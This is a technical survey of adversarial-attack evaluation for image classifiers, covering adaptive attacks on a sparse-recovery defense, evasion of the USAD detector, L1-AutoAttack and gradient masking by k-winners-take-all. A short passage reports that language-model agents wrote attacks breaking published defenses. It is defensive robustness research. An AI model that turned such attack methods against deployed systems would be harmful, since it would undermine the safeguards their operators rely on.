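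A larger gap is that the theorem doesn't involve the classifier. It only bounds the distance between the repaired image and the compressed original, and an adversarial example may lie within that distance. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might reverse-engineer the algorithm and find a change whose repaired version still fools the network, though they thought it unclear how, because they believed the defense was not differentiable. They suggested starting the algorithm from random values so that the attacker could not predict the repaired image exactly. They did not do this in their experiments, on the grounds that existing attacks did not target the defense.

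*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) extended the approach to L2 and L∞ changes and proved guarantees for other recovery algorithms. Those guarantees also concern the recovered signal, so they leave the same gap.

### The original experiments

For each dataset, Bafna and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images, attacked images, and attacked images after repair. They used three existing attacks. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels that most push it toward a chosen wrong class, and changes them up to a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack searches for the smallest set of pixels that fools the network. The adversarial patch is a disc, about 80 pixels across on a 224-by-224 photograph, that makes classifiers label the photograph "toaster".

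| Dataset and attack | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA, 15 pixels | 98.7% | 70.6% | 93.5% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 88.5% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
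| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet, patch | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |

The patch changes far more pixels than the basic algorithm can handle. For that test, Bafna and colleagues tried every block of the image as the patch's possible location and kept the one whose removal left the sparsest remainder. They also used a standard network that had not been trained on compressed images.

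JSMA is a weak attack. By changing 15 pixels, it reduced the unprotected MNIST network's accuracy to 70.6%, whereas the L0 version of PGD reduced a comparable undefended network's accuracy to 3.6% in Croce and Hein's tests. Part of the difference is that JSMA had to make the network predict one randomly chosen class. In the Carlini and Wagner tests, Bafna and colleagues also gave the repair algorithm the exact number of changed pixels in each image, which a defender wouldn't know in practice. Even so, accuracy on MNIST recovered only to 72.8%.

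The main weakness is that they ran each attack on the network alone, then repaired the resulting images and classified them again. None of the three attacks was adaptive, because all were older than the defense and did not account for the repair step.

### Attacking the repair step and the network together

Tramèr and colleagues doubted the result before running any experiments. Changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can be enough to make people read it as a different digit, so they thought it improbable that any defense could keep accuracy above 75% with 55 pixels changed.

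They then rewrote the repair algorithm, using code from Bafna and colleagues, as a first stage of the network in a library that computes derivatives automatically. This took little work because the algorithm was differentiable all along. The cosine transform is linear, and keeping the largest values simply passes the gradient through those values and blocks it for the rest, much as an ordinary network does when it sets negative values to zero. (K-winners-take-all, which the same paper also re-tested, uses a similar operation throughout a network to make its gradients useless.)

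Tramèr and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, one of the attacks in the original evaluation, on this combined model. The attack starts with an L2 attack that may change any pixel. It then freezes the pixels that contribute least at their original values, attacks again using the remaining pixels, and repeats this until the attack fails. They allowed up to 500 gradient steps before each choice of pixels to freeze. To save time, they accepted any wrong answer instead of targeting each wrong class in turn, which would have needed fewer changed pixels but taken ten times as long.

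The attack fooled the defended model with a median of 14.8 changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended network, so the defense added no measurable robustness. The two networks come from different papers, but if the defense had worked as claimed, the gap would have been much larger than differences in training could explain.

The original evaluation gave no median, so the two results can't be compared directly. Bafna and colleagues had reported 77.7% accuracy at 55 pixels, but a median of 14.8 means that at least half the images can be misclassified by changing far fewer pixels. (A median of whole numbers should end in .0 or .5, so 14.8 may be an average. In that case at most 27% of images could need 55 or more pixels, and the conclusion is the same.) Even 14.8 is probably too high, since Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack fooled their own undefended MNIST network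 with a median of nine.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version without random starting values. Randomness would probably not have saved the defense, because an attacker can average gradients over many random starts. The theorem also guarantees that every start leads to nearly the same image, so the attacker would face little uncertainty.

Breaking this defense did not require a new attack. The same attack gave 72.8% accuracy when run on the network alone, but performed as well as on an undefended model when run on the whole pipeline. An evaluator using a fixed ensemble such as Sparse-AutoAttack can repeat the original mistake by generating images on the network alone and adding the preprocessing step afterwards. The ensemble would probably have exposed this defense if run on the whole pipeline, because the gradients were usable.

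Detectors are harder to test with a fixed ensemble of attacks. A detector leaves the classifier's answer unchanged but flags suspicious inputs, so an attacker has to fool the classifier without being flagged. Standard attacks only maximise the classifier's loss, so an adaptive attack has to include evading the detector in its loss.

### A 2026 detector and sparse attacks

A recent detector has results of this kind. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test batches of images instead of single ones. The detector compares a batch of incoming images, usually 50, with a reference set of clean images and asks whether both could come from the same source. It uses two statistics, both computed from the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer:

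- Variance discrepancy measures whether the activations are more or less spread out across the batch than across the clean images.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image 200 times and measures how the activations vary in response.

USAD combines the two into one statistic and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, USAD repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming images together and records how large the statistic gets by chance, so that about 5% of clean batches cause a false alarm. Detection power is the share of attacked batches that USAD flags.

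On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues report a power of 1.000 in their tests with sparse attacks, except at the smallest L1 limit, where it was slightly lower. For L0 they used Sparse-PGD, a white-box attack that optimises the choice of pixels and their values separately, with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. For L1 they used L1-APGD, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, with limits of 10, 20 and 30.

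They describe no version of either attack designed to evade the detector. The sparse results therefore show that USAD can detect attacks that don't take it into account, but provide little evidence of how it performs against an attacker who knows about it. They ran adaptive attacks under L∞ and L2. The L∞ attack maximised the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with a limit of 4/255. It reduced USAD's power from 1.000 to 0.818 with batches of 10 images, and had no effect with batches of 30 or more. But they set their iterative attacks to five steps, which is very few for a serious test. Their adaptive L2 attack took 200 steps per image and reduced power to 0.448 with batches of 50.

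The L1 claim looks more fragile than the L0 claim. At an L1 limit of 10, the covariance statistic alone had a power of only 0.231, while the variance statistic reached 0.977, so detection depended almost entirely on the variance. The adaptive L∞ attack also suppressed the variance statistic most easily, reducing its power from 1.000 to 0.186 with batches of 10. Under Sparse-PGD with 50 or 100 pixels, each statistic alone had a power of 1.000, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

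Tramèr and colleagues used a technique that suits this kind of detector. The attacker picks a real image of another class and alters the original image until the classifier's internal activations match those for the other image. Any statistic computed from those activations then looks normal. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a built-in detector, the attack succeeded 99% of the time under an L∞ limit. A sparse version might fail, because changing 10 or 20 pixels gives an attacker much less freedom to match activations and USAD's noise test adds another obstacle, but this would need to be tested.

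An attacker may be able to evade USAD more simply, by mixing a few adversarial images with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a separate L∞ experiment. USAD flagged 65.0% of batches of 50 when a tenth of the images were adversarial, but only 5.0% when one image was, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The sparse tests followed the main protocol, in which every image in the batch is adversarial, so their power of 1.000 applies only to sustained attacks and can't be converted into a robust accuracy for single images.

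### Automated adaptive attacks

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could write adaptive attacks, a task Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible to automate. They gave agents the code of 51 published defense implementations and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. They counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its original value.

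The best single agent in that first version, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 published implementations. It got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable, the same step that exposed the Fourier defense to attack. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that several agents together broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. These results are for 2025 models, and *Claudini* (2026) has since described attacks on language models, written by an agent, that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

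The benchmark does not measure robustness to sparse attacks. It tests every defense under an L∞ limit, and it omits the defense by Bafna and colleagues. Extending it to sparse attacks would be fairly simple, because it scores an attack by checking the finished images, and counting changed pixels is as easy as measuring the largest change.

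## Models trained for several norms and the L1 version of AutoAttack

Tramèr and Boneh could not train a single MNIST model that resisted L1, L2 and L∞ attacks well at the same time. Two other groups worked on the problem on CIFAR-10, and their models appeared to withstand every change with an L1 norm of up to 12 on more than half of the test images. In 2021, Croce and Hein retested three of these models and found lower robust accuracy for all of them.

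| Model | Unaltered images | Reported at L1 limit 12 | L1-AutoAttack at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6% | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| MSD | 82.1% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| MNG-AC | 82.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% |

The drops are modest, and the models are still far more robust than ordinary ones. The original tests were fairly careful, but they used L1 attacks with a geometric flaw that the attacks' designers had overlooked.

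### What the developers claimed

AVG and MSD come from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter. Both use adversarial training against three PGD attacks, with limits of 0.03 for L∞ and 12 for L1. The L2 limit in training was 0.5 for MSD but 0.3 for AVG, which performed best with the smaller limit. AVG trains on three adversarial examples of each training image, one from each attack.

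Multi steepest descent (MSD) makes a single adversarial example. At each of 50 steps, it computes a candidate image for each of the three norms, projects each candidate onto the limit for its norm, and continues from the one with the highest loss. An attack can therefore begin with L∞ steps and end with L1 steps.

Maini and colleagues tested both models on 1,000 images with three L1 attacks, each run from ten random starting points: an L1 version of PGD with 100 steps, the Pointwise Attack, and random black and white noise. Nearly all the evidence came from PGD. AVG's robust accuracy was 54.0% under PGD alone, 77.0% under the Pointwise Attack and 80.7% under the noise. It was also 54.0% under all three together, so the other two attacks did not lower the figure. Any weakness in this version of PGD would therefore have inflated the claimed robustness.

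Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, wanted to make such training cheaper. Their method, MNG-AC, picks one of the three attacks at random for each batch of images instead of running all of them. It also uses a small second network, the generator, which adds noise to training images. Each update has three parts:

1. Update the classifier provisionally on the noisy images.
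2. Adjust the generator so that the provisional classifier does better on adversarial examples.
3. Discard the provisional update and train the real classifier on the adversarial examples, with a penalty if it gives different class probabilities to the original, noisy and adversarial versions of an image.

Training took 8.4 hours, compared with more than 16 for their own versions of AVG and MSD. The final paper gives an L1 robust accuracy of 65.4% at a limit of 2000/255, or about 7.84. The 55.0% figure comes from an earlier version, and Madaan and colleagues told Croce and Hein that it was for a limit of 12. Reading it as a result for 7.84 would underrate the model by about ten points.

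### SLIDE and the choice of coordinates

The steepest L1 step without the box changes one coordinate, so a hundred steps reach at most a hundred of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, and usually far fewer, because the attack returns to some of them. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, short for sparse L1 descent, to make faster progress. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to leave the box.
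2. Select the coordinates with the largest gradients in absolute value, by default the top 1%, which is 31 on CIFAR-10.
3. Move all of them by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, so that the movements add up to the chosen step size.
4. Bring the result back within the L1 limit and the box.

With a limit of 12, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with a step size of 3.06, which moves each of 31 coordinates by about 0.1. On undefended models, it raised the loss far more than single-coordinate steps did. It was also competitive with EAD, the slower elastic-net attack.

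The PGD attack of Maini and colleagues is similar but sparser. It draws a new number between 5 and 20 at every step and moves that many coordinates, with a total step size of 1. They varied the number because they observed that this reduced gradient masking.

### Projecting first and clipping afterwards

Both attacks end the step by projecting the proposed image onto the L1 limit as if pixel values had no bounds, and then clipping the values to between 0 and 1. This is a mistake, but it is easy to miss because the result always satisfies both constraints.

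An image with two coordinates shows what goes wrong. The original is (0.9, 0.5), the L1 limit is 0.5, and the gradient step moves the image to (1.9, 0.9). The changes are 1.0 and 0.4, which total 1.4. To reduce the total to 0.5, the L1 projection subtracts the same amount from each change, stopping at zero. Here it subtracts 0.5, which leaves changes of 0.5 and 0 and gives the image (1.4, 0.5). Clipping then reduces 1.4 to 1.0, so the attack ends at (1.0, 0.5) and uses only 0.1 of its limit of 0.5.

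The nearest image that satisfies both constraints is (1.0, 0.9), which uses the whole limit. The first coordinate could rise by at most 0.1, which left 0.4 for the second, the same increase the gradient step had proposed. The old method used the whole limit on the first coordinate, then lost most of that change to clipping and left the second coordinate unchanged. SLIDE's rule about coordinates at the edge of the box doesn't prevent this, because it applies only once a coordinate has reached the edge.

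Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger L1 change than the exact projection, and gives a strictly smaller one under weak conditions. They also simulated steps from random images. When a step moved fewer than about 50 coordinates, projecting and then clipping typically landed well inside the L1 limit, while the exact projection stayed on its boundary. SLIDE moves 31 coordinates per step, which is within this range.

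### The exact projection

Let x be the original image and u the proposed one. For each coordinate i, write d_i = |u_i − x_i| for the proposed change, and r_i for the room left in that direction: 1 − x_i if the proposal is an increase, and x_i if it is a decrease. The exact projection keeps the direction of every change and sets its size to

w_i = max( 0, min( d_i − λ, r_i ) )

The number λ is the amount deducted in every coordinate. It is zero if the capped changes min(d_i, r_i) add up to at most ε. Otherwise it is the value that makes the w_i add up to exactly ε.

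In the example, the proposed changes are 1.0 and 0.4, and the room is 0.1 and 0.5. The capped changes are 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5, so no deduction is necessary. With a stricter limit of 0.3, λ would be 0.2, and the result would be (1.0, 0.7). The first coordinate would still change by 0.1 after the deduction, because its proposal overshot the box by 0.9.

Finding λ is fast, with a running time that grows as d log d in the number of coordinates d, the same as for the ordinary L1 projection. As λ grows, the sum of the w_i falls in straight segments, and its slope can change only where λ equals some d_i or some d_i − r_i. The algorithm sorts these values, 6,144 of them on CIFAR-10, and checks the segments between them in order until it finds the one where the sum equals ε. Solving a linear equation then gives λ. Another group had published the form of the solution in 2019, as Croce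 and Hein acknowledge, but without an algorithm.

Using the exact projection in SLIDE and in the PGD attack of Maini and colleagues improved both attacks in almost all cases, but only slightly, so most of the eventual gain had to come from other changes.

### The steepest step under the box constraint

The box also changes which step is steepest. For a gradient g, the best step δ for a locally linear loss solves

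maximise g · δ, with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1

The solution ranks the coordinates by the absolute value of their gradients. Starting with the largest, it moves each coordinate to the edge of the box in the direction that raises the loss, until the budget runs out. The last coordinate moves only as far as the remaining budget allows.

The support of this step is the number of coordinates it changes, which depends on the room available to each. If pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then so is the room. The expected support is then the average number of such values that must be added before their sum exceeds ε, which is very close to 2ε + 2/3 for limits of this size. Croce and Hein calculate an expected support of 24.67 at ε = 12.

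This partly justifies SLIDE, whose default of 31 coordinates per step is close to the right number. But real pixel values aren't evenly spread, and the right number varies with the image and the gradient. When Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five different settings on twelve models, the default worked best on eight. On AVG, robust accuracy was 71.7% with 3 coordinates per step, 53.8% with 31, 51.8% with 92 and 64.7% with 307. To get the best result from SLIDE, an evaluator would have to tune it for every model.

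### L1-APGD

L1-APGD takes the same kind of step as SLIDE and uses the exact projection, but it sets the number of coordinates it moves and the step size automatically, so neither needs tuning. Moving only 25 coordinates per step would be too slow for an attack with a hundred steps, so it starts with a fifth of all coordinates (614 on CIFAR-10) and a step size equal to the limit ε. With ε = 12, each of these coordinates moves by about 0.02.

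After every 4% of its steps, the attack looks at the image with the highest loss so far and adjusts both settings:

- **Number of coordinates.** It counts how many coordinates of that image differ from the original, and moves two thirds as many in each of the next steps. If the best image has 300 changed coordinates, the next steps move 200.
- **Step size.** If the number of coordinates per step has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, but never lets it drop below ε/10. If the number has fallen by more, it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best image.

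If the number is stable, the search has probably found roughly the right sparsity and needs finer steps. If it falls, the attack can now reach changes that its earlier, denser steps could not, so large steps become useful again. By the end of a run, the attack changes about 2ε coordinates per step on average, which is close to the theoretical value, although no rule requires this.

Croce and Hein also start the full attack with a larger limit. The most harmful images probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to reach from inside, and a larger limit puts these images in the interior. The attack spends the first 30% of its steps at a limit of 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at the actual limit, ε. When ε is 12, for example, the three limits are 36, 24 and 12. Between phases, the attack projects its result onto the set allowed by the next smaller limit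 and continues from there. Only images from the final phase count as adversarial examples.

On two models examined in detail, L1-APGD without these phases did better in 25 steps than SLIDE and the other older PGD attack did in 100. Adding the phases improved the results further. The extra computation is minor, since 100 steps on 1,000 images took 27 seconds on a small network, compared with 25 for SLIDE.

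### A Square Attack for L1

The original Square Attack covered only L∞ and L2, so Croce and Hein adapted the L2 version to L1. At each iteration, the attack picks two square windows of equal size at random positions. It cancels the change in one and puts the freed budget, plus any unused budget, into the other. It keeps the new image if the margin between the correct class and its closest competitor shrinks. The windows get smaller as the attack goes on.

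The L1 version worked poorly at first because it clipped images to the box only after generating them. Tripling the whole change at each iteration and then applying the exact projection fixed this. The projection makes the tripled change sparser by subtracting the same amount, λ, from the size of every coordinate. If λ is 0.3, a coordinate change of 0.05 is tripled to 0.15 and then reduced to zero, while a change of 0.4 is tripled to 1.2 and then reduced to 0.9, or to whatever fits in the box if that is less.

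With 5,000 queries at a limit of 12, this attack did better than the Pointwise Attack on all twelve models in the study. It reduced AVG's robust accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 77.4% for the Pointwise Attack and 81.3% for ZO-ADMM, another black-box method. ZO-ADMM usually found an adversarial example but could not shrink the change below the limit within 5,000 queries.

### The full ensemble

L1-AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

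| Attack | Information used | Runs | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 5 | 100 steps |
| L1-APGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 5 | 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted version | Gradients | 9 | 100 steps |
| L1 Square Attack | Class scores | 1 | 5,000 queries |

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, where logits are the raw class scores. The targeted version aims at a particular wrong class t by maximising

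− (z_y − z_t) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t that of the target, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the value unchanged, so very large scores can't stall this attack as they can stall one that uses cross-entropy.

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image, steps to that boundary, and blends the result with a point closer to the original. Once it has a misclassified image, it moves part of the way back to the original and repeats the process. At a limit of 12, FAB succeeds on an image if the smallest change it finds is at most 12. FAB already had an L1 version, so Croce and Hein could include it unchanged.

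### Where the reported accuracy went

Readers can follow the three models from the original figures to the final ones in the published results. Croce and Hein's tests all used 1,000 images.

| Attack at L1 limit 12 | AVG | MSD | MNG-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 54.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| SLIDE, 10 runs | 52.3% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| L1-APGD with cross-entropy, 1 run | 50.4% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
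| L1-APGD with cross-entropy, 5 runs | 48.9% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| L1-APGD with both losses, 5 runs each | 46.8% | 46.5% | 51.9% |
| L1-AutoAttack | 46.8% | 46.5% | 51.9% |

On AVG and MSD, a single run of L1-APGD did better than ten runs of SLIDE or of the original PGD attack, so the improvement did not come from using more computation. On MNG-AC, the new geometry hardly helped. Five runs with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by less than a point, and most of the drop came from adding the targeted loss, which lowered it by a little over two points on all three models.

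MNG-AC's accuracy under SLIDE was 55.1%, almost identical to the 55.0% its developers reported. This suggests that Croce and Hein's sample of images was no harder than the original one, and that the later drop in accuracy is real.

None of the three models shows signs of gradient masking. The Square Attack alone left their robust accuracy between 62.8% and 68.4%, far higher than L1-APGD did. The models' gradients were informative, but the earlier attacks used them poorly. FAB alone would not have exposed the problem either, since it left robust accuracy at 59.5% on AVG, 53.5% on MSD and 54.7% on MNG-AC.

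The re-test also widened MNG-AC's lead over AVG from one point in the original figures to five. A ranking at one limit may not hold at another. AVG and MSD are nearly level at a limit of 12, but AVG leads at 8, by 60.3% to 58.2%, and MSD led at 16, by 40.9% to 38.9%, in a test with only one run of L1-APGD.

Maini and colleagues' main claim, robustness to all three norms at once, hardly changes. They reported 47.0% accuracy for MSD under all attacks combined, and the new L1 result lowers that to 46.5% or less. AVG's combined accuracy of 40.6% was mainly due to L∞ attacks, so a better L1 attack has less effect on it.

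Croce and Hein also trained their own model with L1-APGD, and it was more robust to L1 attacks than MNG-AC. In the final version of their paper, Madaan and colleagues call this comparison unfair, because MNG-AC has to resist three kinds of attack and improving robustness to one partly reduces robustness to the others. That is a reasonable objection to comparing the training methods, but the trade-off doesn't explain the drop from 55.0% to 51.9%, which concerns the same model at the same limit. Their final evaluation used AutoAttack for L∞ and L2, but still used SLIDE, EAD and random noise for L1.

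Their EAD result also shows how much an attack's settings matter. In their tests, EAD reduced MNG-AC's accuracy to 79.3% at a limit of 7.84. When Croce and Hein ran EAD with nine rounds of 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 62.6% at a limit of 8. The tiny difference in limits can't explain a gap of almost 17 points.

### Comparison with the older attacks

Croce and Hein compared the new ensemble with the older attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 models. Besides the three above and the one trained with L1-APGD, the set included three models trained for L2 and five for L∞. The older attacks had generous budgets:

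- EAD ran for nine rounds of 1,000 steps.
- ALMA, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight of its penalty terms as it runs, had 1,000 steps.
- SLIDE had ten runs of 100 steps.
- B&B, the attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, also had ten runs of 100 steps. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the class boundary towards the original.

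In the pooled column below, an image counts as broken if any of these four attacks or the Pointwise Attack broke it. The table covers nine of the models and leaves out a k-winners-take-all network and two models with contrastive training.

| Model | EAD | ALMA | SLIDE | B&B | Older attacks pooled | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with L1-APGD | 63.3% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
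| MNG-AC | 54.5% | 54.3% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| AVG | 50.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| MSD | 50.1% | 49.8% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| L2, ResNet-50 with extra data | 46.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 32.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| L2, ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 34.7% | 30.6% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| L2, ResNet-18 | 33.9% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 24.2% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| L∞, WideResNet with extra data | 26.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
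| L∞, ResNet-50 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

L1-AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the pooled older attacks on seven of the twelve models, the same on one, and a higher one on four. It trailed the pool most, by 0.7 points, on one of the contrastive models. It trailed by 0.6 points on the model trained with L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein suspect had learned to resist L1-APGD in particular. On MNG-AC the difference was one image out of 1,000. At a limit of 8, L1-AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy on nine models and tied on three. It used less than half of the pool's total budget.

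The four older attacks were less reliable when used alone. B&B was the best of them on most models and beat the full L1-AutoAttack ensemble on one, the model trained with L1-APGD. But under each of the four, at least one model's robust accuracy was more than ten points higher than under L1-AutoAttack. B&B is also slow on large images. On ImageNet, 100 steps for 1,000 images took about an hour, while L1-APGD needed just over four minutes.

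These results support using L1-AutoAttack as a standard first test, but its figures are still upper bounds, since the older pool did better on four models. Croce and Hein do not report figures for the old and new attacks combined, and those might be lower still.

### Which attacks in the ensemble matter

FAB and the Square Attack added nothing to the two versions of L1-APGD on the AVG, MSD and MNG-AC models. In 2025, *Less Is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, examined what each part of the standard AutoAttack adds by switching the parts on and off. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, and tested only L∞ and L2 limits.

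On the three models without masked gradients, the two APGD attacks accounted for nearly all the broken images. Against one of these models, under L∞, APGD broke 38.8% of images with cross-entropy alone and 41.4% with the targeted loss added. Adding FAB and then the Square Attack left the share at 41.4%, while the average number of model evaluations per image rose from 1,260 to 5,792. Random starting points and averaging over random transformations made almost no difference.

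The fourth model, a k-winners-take-all network, does mask its gradients. The Square Attack raised the share of images successfully attacked on this model from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models, and the full ensemble when an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's results show the same pattern under L1. Adding FAB and the Square Attack to L1-APGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on eleven of their twelve models, but by 10.3 points, from 27.2% to 16.9%, on the twelfth, a k-winners-take-all network.

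The recommendation is difficult to apply because an evaluator often doesn't know in advance whether a model masks its gradients, and the Square Attack is the only one of the four attacks that can reveal masking without using gradients. FAB is easier to leave out because it also depends on gradients and found almost nothing new in either study. A compromise that takes less computation would be to run the Square Attack on a few hundred images, including some that APGD failed to break, and then on the rest if it breaks any of those.

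## Three defenses that L1-AutoAttack cut below 20 percent

At an L1 limit of 12, L1-AutoAttack cut robust accuracy to below 20% on five of the twelve models Croce and Hein tested. Two of the five are standard models adversarially trained against L∞ changes. Another is the k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are useless by design. The last two used contrastive pre-training, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image before it sees any labels. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) had reported an L1 robust accuracy of 81.18% for one of them, RoCL. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu and Yang, 2020) had reported 59.63% for the other, AMOC.

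The table shows what each attack left at the same limit. The RoCL column is for a retrained copy.

| Attack at L1 limit 12 | k-winners-take-all | RoCL, retrained | AMOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.8% |
| FAB | 78.6% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| ALMA | 75.0% | 22.9% | 14.5% |
| B&B | 59.3% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| EAD | 34.4% | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| SLIDE | 22.5% | 19.9% | 13.9% |
| L1-APGD, both losses | 27.2% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
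| Pointwise Attack | 36.2% | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| Square Attack | 20.2% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| L1-AutoAttack | 16.9% | 15.1% | 7.6% |

The low final figures for the three defenses have different explanations. On RoCL and AMOC, every gradient attack did better than the two black-box attacks, but on k-winners-take-all, the Square Attack beat all the gradient attacks, two of which hardly worked.

### How k-winners-take-all disables gradients

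Each layer of an ordinary network computes a list of values, sets the negative ones to zero and passes the rest on. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) changes only this rule, so that each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. Here k is a fixed share of the layer's size, usually 10% or 20%, and is unrelated to the k of an L0 limit. At 10%, a layer with 65,536 values keeps 6,553 of them.

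Suppose a layer has four values, 3, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.5, and keeps the two largest. A neuron in the next layer multiplies the four by 1, 4, −4 and 1 and adds the results. It receives 3 and 2.01, so its output is 11.04. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value from 2.00 to 2.02, that value replaces the second, and the output falls to −5.08. Under the ordinary rule, all four values would pass, and the same change would move the output only from 3.54 to 3.46.

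This jump can't be predicted from the gradient. Before the swap, the layer blocks the third value, so the derivative of the output with respect to that value is exactly zero. An ordinary network also blocks values, but its cutoff is zero, so the output doesn't jump when a value crosses it. This layer's cutoff is the k-th largest value, which can be far from zero. Keeping a smaller share of the values raises the cutoff and makes the jumps larger.

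A swap in an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer and causes more swaps there. Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer with random weights, the discontinuities become denser as the layer gets wider. In a wide network, almost any small change to the image therefore crosses some discontinuities, and the gradient at the starting point describes only a tiny region around that point.

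Training still works, although the loss can also jump when the weights change. Different images activate largely different sets of values, so a small weight update causes swaps for only a few images. The training loss sums over many images, so the jumps mostly disappear in the total.

### The original evaluation

Xiao and colleagues said they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They ran all their attacks under L∞ limits and reported no L1 figure, so the 16.9% in the table does not contradict a published L1 claim. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept at least 50.7% accuracy under every attack they tried, compared with 43.6% for the same network with the ordinary rule. The figures were 52.4% and 46.3% for a DenseNet-121, a larger architecture that Croce and Hein also tested.

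Xiao and colleagues knew that gradient masking is likely when a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, and they reported that they had not seen this. But all their black-box tests were transfer attacks. The one they considered strongest built its examples on a separately trained copy of the defended network. Under that attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 67.2% accuracy, well above its accuracy under white-box attack.

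This test was unlikely to reveal gradient masking. A transfer attack computes gradients on the source network, and if that network is another k-winners-take-all model, its gradients are just as poor. If the source is an ordinary network, the gradients are better, but the adversarial examples may not transfer to the defended model. An attack that queries the defended model directly avoids both problems, but Xiao and colleagues did not run one.

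### The L1 results on k-winners-take-all

An evaluator who used only ALMA would have put this model's L1 robust accuracy at 75.0%, just 4.4 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. Several other results in Croce and Hein's tests point to masking:

- With 100 steps, ALMA left 74.5%. With 1,000 steps and the settings recommended for that length, it left 75.0%.
- Raising the limit from 8 to 12 lowered the accuracy under ALMA by only 0.3 points and under B&B by 1.3. On AVG, one of the models trained for several norms, it lowered both by more than 13 points.
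- Repeating SLIDE ten times from random starting points lowered the accuracy from 33.3% to 22.5%. On AVG, the same repetition gained only 1.5 points.

The last result suggests that SLIDE succeeded partly by luck. If the gradient led reliably to adversarial examples, one run would find most of those that ten runs find. The number of coordinates moved per step also mattered. A single run did better with three than with the default of 31, leaving 28.2%. With three coordinates, SLIDE's usual step moves each by about 1, which is the full pixel range. Such steps jump over many discontinuities at once and resemble random search more than careful ascent.

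FAB and B&B probably do badly because they rely on a well-behaved boundary between classes. In a network whose output changes abruptly everywhere, the boundary is likely to be broken into many small pieces, so a local estimate of its direction soon becomes useless.

The Square Attack needs no such estimate. It only compares the margin before and after each random change, without using the slope, so jumps in the margin do no harm. They can even help, because each of the attack's 5,000 queries is another chance to land on an unusually low value.

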